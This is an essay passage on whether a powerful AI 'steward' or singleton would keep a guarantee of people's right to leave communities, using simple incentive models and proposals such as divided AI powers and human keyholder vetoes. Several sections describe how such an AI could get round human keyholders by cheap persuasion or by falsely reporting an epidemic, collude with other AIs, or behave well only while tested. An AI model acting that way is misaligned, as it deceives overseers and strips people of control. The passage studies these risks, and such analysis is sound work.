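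In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 units a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and the leader discounts future income at 5 percent a year. The leader and each rival have 30 captains, each of whom will fight only if he expects 2.5 units a year. The leader pays his captains 75 units a year in total and keeps 15. If he keeps his promise to pay them, his position is worth 100 units to him, allowing for the even chance that he loses each battle.

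Suppose he cheats a captain, and the others respond by refusing to fight for him the next time a challenger comes. Until then he can keep all 90 units a year, which is worth 360 to him. He would therefore cheat, and because the captains know this, they would never have joined him. If they can instead depose him as soon as he cheats, cheating is worth nothing and his promise is credible. Myerson calls the first arrangement a weak court and the second a strong court, and finds that leaders who compete for power do better with a court that can remove them, because otherwise they cannot recruit anyone.

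A singleton has no challengers. If the leader in the example had none either, and his captains could only refuse to fight, he could keep all the revenue forever, which is worth 1,800 units. Their refusal would not matter because there would be no next battle. Myerson also points out that a leader who could replace captains at no cost would have no reason to pay them. An AI that can copy itself is close to that position.

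Even a strong court protects only its members. Myerson's basic social contract is between a leader and his active supporters, not the whole population. The captains would depose him for withholding their pay, but they might not care if he locked up a farmer's daughter.

### When closing the gates pays

A simpler model shows how far a steward's need for its subjects could protect their right to leave. Suppose the steward would make a one-time gain of *g* by stopping people from leaving. Its subjects would then withdraw their cooperation, and it would lose *L* in every later year. If *d* is the weight the steward gives to next year relative to this one, the total loss in today's terms is *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* and so on, which adds up to *dL*/(1 − *d*). The steward has no incentive to break the guarantee if *g* is no greater than this total.

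Let *g* be 100 and *d* be 0.9. If *L* is 20, closing the gates would gain the steward 100 but lose it 180, so it keeps them open. If *L* is 5, it would lose only 45, so it closes them. The guarantee fails once *L* drops below about 11.

These subjects never return to work once the steward closes the gates. If they returned after five years, the loss with *L* at 20 would be only about 74, and the steward would close the gates and wait. They would have to hold out for eight years to deter it. The steward's gain might also recur every year instead of coming once, and *L* would then have to be above 111.

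Automation lowers *L* because machines could do most of what people do when they cooperate, such as growing food, paying taxes out of what they earn, keeping records and guarding gates. If machines took over three-quarters of this, *L* would fall from 20 to 5, and the steward would have reason to break a promise it previously had good reason to keep.

Machines would also replace officials who might refuse an order. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that civil servants and police officers have an incentive not to carry out unlawful acts if they expect a later, law-abiding government not to enforce them. A border guard who thinks the present government will soon fall, for example, has to consider how the next one will treat him. This incentive would not affect a robot guard built to obey, and it would not arise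 under a permanent steward because no other government would follow.

Patience has the opposite effect. If *d* is 0.99, the steward would lose 495 even with an *L* of only 5. An AI with no natural lifespan might well care that much about the distant future, which could make it more trustworthy than a king who expects to die in ten years. But patience protects people only if *L* is greater than zero.

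A kind steward would have nothing to gain by blocking exit, so *g* would be zero or less and the guarantee would hold whatever the value of *L*. Its subjects would then be relying on the steward's goals, which is why some proposals try to fix those goals permanently.

### Fixed goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that this is possible. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values almost perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Human institutions change because their founders die and their successors want different things. An AI can keep exact copies of the founding documents, and of minds that understood what the founders meant. It can also compare its own copies and correct any that have changed.

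Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, and the AI restores whatever most copies contain. With three copies whose errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in a million. With five, it is about 1 in 100 million. An institution needs similarly low risks to last a million years, since even a 50% chance of surviving that long requires an average yearly risk of failure below about 1 in 1.4 million.

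*What is lock-in* reports a definition by Riedel under which an AGI singleton with stable values has locked those values in. If one of those values was that nobody should be held in a community against their will, the right to internal exit would be about as permanent as anything people could make.

Perfectly stable goals are a serious answer to Hobbes, who held that a sovereign can release himself from a law "when he pleaseth". If those goals included protecting the right to leave, the steward would never choose to revoke it, so no court above the steward would be needed to enforce it.

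Making the right to leave irrevocable depends on giving the steward the correct goals at the start, which copying cannot ensure. If the original contains a mistake, every copy will contain it, and the AI will restore the mistake whenever a copy loses it. The steward would also have to apply its goals to cases the founders never considered. For example, they might guarantee that every person may leave, and a community might later run uploaded minds on its own computers. Copying an upload to another community might count as letting her leave, or as creating someone new while she stays behind. A preserved mind could say what the founders would have thought, but they might have had no view or a foolish one.

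### Several AIs with divided powers

If people cannot be sure of one AI's goals, they could divide its powers among several AIs. One might run the gates, another the power supply and a third the machines that carry out the others' orders. Or five AIs might share control of the gates, so that any one could open them but all five would have to agree to close them. This would copy the English settlement, in which neither king nor Parliament could do everything alone.

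In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a simple argument for dividing power. They suppose that a democratic country's leader has a 20 percent chance of trying to turn an AGI project into an autocracy. If the leaders of four countries would all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The same calculation applies to AIs if their failures are independent.

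AIs might be less independent of one another than politicians are, since they might share training data, methods and makers. A shared flaw could then affect all of them at once, as a panic can affect several states. If the flaw had a 5 percent chance of turning all four AIs, adding more of the same kind could not bring the risk below 5 percent. In a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's post, Ebenezer Dukakis makes a similar point about governments. He suggests that voters in different democracies might come to treat national elections as contests over global policy, leaving the world with effectively one electorate and a single point of failure. He would design global governance to withstand as many simultaneous failures as possible.

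The makers could commission AIs from rival teams using different methods, which should help with shared flaws. But if all the AIs gained from blocking exit, they could agree to block it as readily as human rulers could, and perhaps more easily if they could inspect one another's programs. One AI might also become much more capable than the others, and the formal division of powers would then no longer constrain it.

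### Human beings with keys

People could instead keep a veto over closing the gates. The locks Yarvin designed for a realm's weapons could be adapted so that the machines at the gates would close them only if 501 of 1,000 human keyholders agreed. The keyholders could refuse a closure but could not give the steward orders, so they would not simply replace it as sovereign.

The steward might then try to win over the keyholders. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) presents a model in which a constitution binds a powerful leader by giving legislators reasons to oppose him, which makes them more costly to bribe or repress. Similarly, the keyholders' veto holds if obtaining their consent would cost the steward more than closing the gates is worth to it. Suppose closing the gates is worth 100 units and the steward needs 501 consents. At 1 unit each, they would cost 501 units,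 and the veto holds. If a very persuasive AI can obtain each consent for 0.1 units, the total drops to about 50 and the veto fails. The keyholders may also know only what the steward tells them, in which case it can get their consent by falsely reporting an epidemic.

Keyholders with a broader veto, such as the power to switch the steward off, would hesitate to use it over one closed border, because nobody would then stop communities from attacking each other or elders from locking their gates. The steward would predict this. A narrow veto over the gates avoids this problem, but the steward could bypass that veto by building new barriers that have no locks for the keyholders to open.

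### Communities that can defend themselves

The communities could have the means to defend themselves, as the Huguenots did with their fortresses. If each had its own weapons, computers and power supply, the steward would lose more by attacking them. This would raise *L* even in a fully automated economy, because communities could resist without having useful work to withdraw.

It would also make internal exit harder to enforce, because a wall that keeps the steward's soldiers out of the farming community also keeps out the officers who come when the woman calls for help. The steward needs enough power to open any one community's gates, but not enough to close them all.

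In principle, a steward could be strong enough to protect exit from any one community but weak enough for a large alliance to stop. Suppose there are 1,000 equally strong communities and the steward is as strong as 100 of them. It can easily overpower one community that holds people captive, but it would lose to 200 that resisted together. Alexander wanted UniGov to be stronger than any alliance of its members if possible, which would leave no alliance able to stop it. A steward that a large alliance could stop might sometimes fail to stop a large alliance of aggressors.

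The communities would still face Weingast's coordination problem, and the balance would be hard to maintain. If the steward's strength doubled every year while theirs stayed the same, it would match all 1,000 communities combined in a little over three years. They would need to be able to measure its strength and be willing to act early, perhaps against a steward that had so far behaved well.

### Who sets the terms at the start

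All these devices are easier to install before the steward has gained power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why there may be little time to do so. If AI progress were fast enough and stayed concentrated in one project, the first organisation to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. Its leaders would have to choose the constitution or specification that the AI followed. The obvious choice would be to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the constitution. The project could later hand power back, but only if it chose to.

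Myerson's leader accepts a strong court because he needs captains before the battle. An AGI project similarly needs engineers, electricity, chips and tolerant governments while it is developing the system. Forethought mentions that other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make semiconductors. In the simple model, *L* is high during development and may soon be close to zero. Anyone who wants the right to leave written into the steward, and enforceable by somebody outside it, should therefore insist on it during development.

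Forethought tentatively recommends that governments lead the project, and that several democracies share control so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It would fix each country's share of the votes, roughly by size, because a country might otherwise seize power by multiplying its digital citizens. Forethought admits that the shares could become badly disproportionate over time. It describes these ideas as unfinished, and says they matter only to the extent that the world-government scenario is likely.

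It also recommends making the first arrangement explicitly temporary, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did when they signed interim agreements in 1964, which permanent ones replaced in 1973. People would then have time to think, with AI's help, before settling anything for good. This is sensible, since nobody now knows how to write a constitution for a million years. But Intelsat's members had their own governments, armies and money throughout. If the AGI project had overwhelming power by the time its interim mandate expired, somebody would still have to make it renegotiate, just as somebody would have to make a steward keep its promise to let people leave.

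The same difficulty affects countries left out of the project. Forethought wants them to receive large benefits and credible reassurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty, partly so that they do not steal its models or attack it out of fear. Those reassurances would be credible only if the excluded countries kept some power to punish a breach.

### What anyone could check today

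A steward built to always let people leave would reassure them only if they could tell that it was built that way. The evidence from current AI systems is discouraging. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not.

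AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that people judge this from the system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. Often one AI reviews another's actions, along with the reasoning the second AI writes while planning.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced the institute's report on how this kind of oversight could degrade, which drew on 25 expert interviews. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had tested new models and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

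The AI company Anthropic has similar worries. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says its interpretability team has shifted from a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about eighteen months. One reason is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would mean people catch fewer problems by reading outputs and stated reasoning. The team is therefore working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

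Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that can deceive people, and can tell when they are testing it, might seem harmless in tests but act differently in use. This would be especially hard for a steward's makers to deal with, because they need to know what it will do once nobody can stop it. They could simulate that situation, but a capable AI might recognise the simulation.

People might still find a way to verify a steward's goals, since direct inspection is improving and AIs might help to check one another. But as of December 2026, nobody can examine an advanced AI and confirm what it would do with unchallenged power, let alone over a thousand years. It is easier to check who holds the keys, how many machines the steward has and whether the communities can still defend themselves, so for now a guarantee that rests on outside power would be easier to verify than one that rests on the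 steward's character.

### A guarantee that nobody can correct

If somebody solved all of these problems and made the guarantee irrevocable, nobody could repair it if it turned out to be wrong.

The United States came close to making such a mistake. In March 1861 Congress tried to keep the slave states in the Union by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot. Four years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the earlier amendment had taken effect and an incorruptible machine had enforced it, slavery might still be legal.

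The right to leave is far better to make permanent, but its terms could still be mistaken. The founders might let parents take their children anywhere and discover too late that some communities raise children for experiments. They might forbid the steward ever to block an exit and then face a disease that kills half the people it infects. They might also define a person as a living human being, which would deny every upload the right to leave. An exception for emergencies would help with the disease, but it would return some discretion to the steward, which would have to decide what counted as an emergency.

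One compromise is to make the guarantee easy to extend and hard to reduce. A simple majority of communities could add uploads to the people it protects, while removing anyone might take three-quarters of the communities in two votes twenty years apart. This would let people correct most omissions quickly and prevent communities from revoking the right to leave in a panic. But a guarantee that was too generous would take at least twenty years to narrow, and the disease could spread in the meantime. The compromise also assumes the steward would obey the vote, so the communities would still need some power over it.

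If that hold were strong enough for them to depose the steward, the steward would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Some of the dangers a singleton was supposed to remove would then return. Communities strong enough to resist together might fight one another instead, or refuse the monitoring Bostrom thinks could become necessary.

A steward with unchangeable goals could permanently guarantee the right to leave while remaining the only steward. But if its makers had got those goals wrong, its subjects would have no way to change it.
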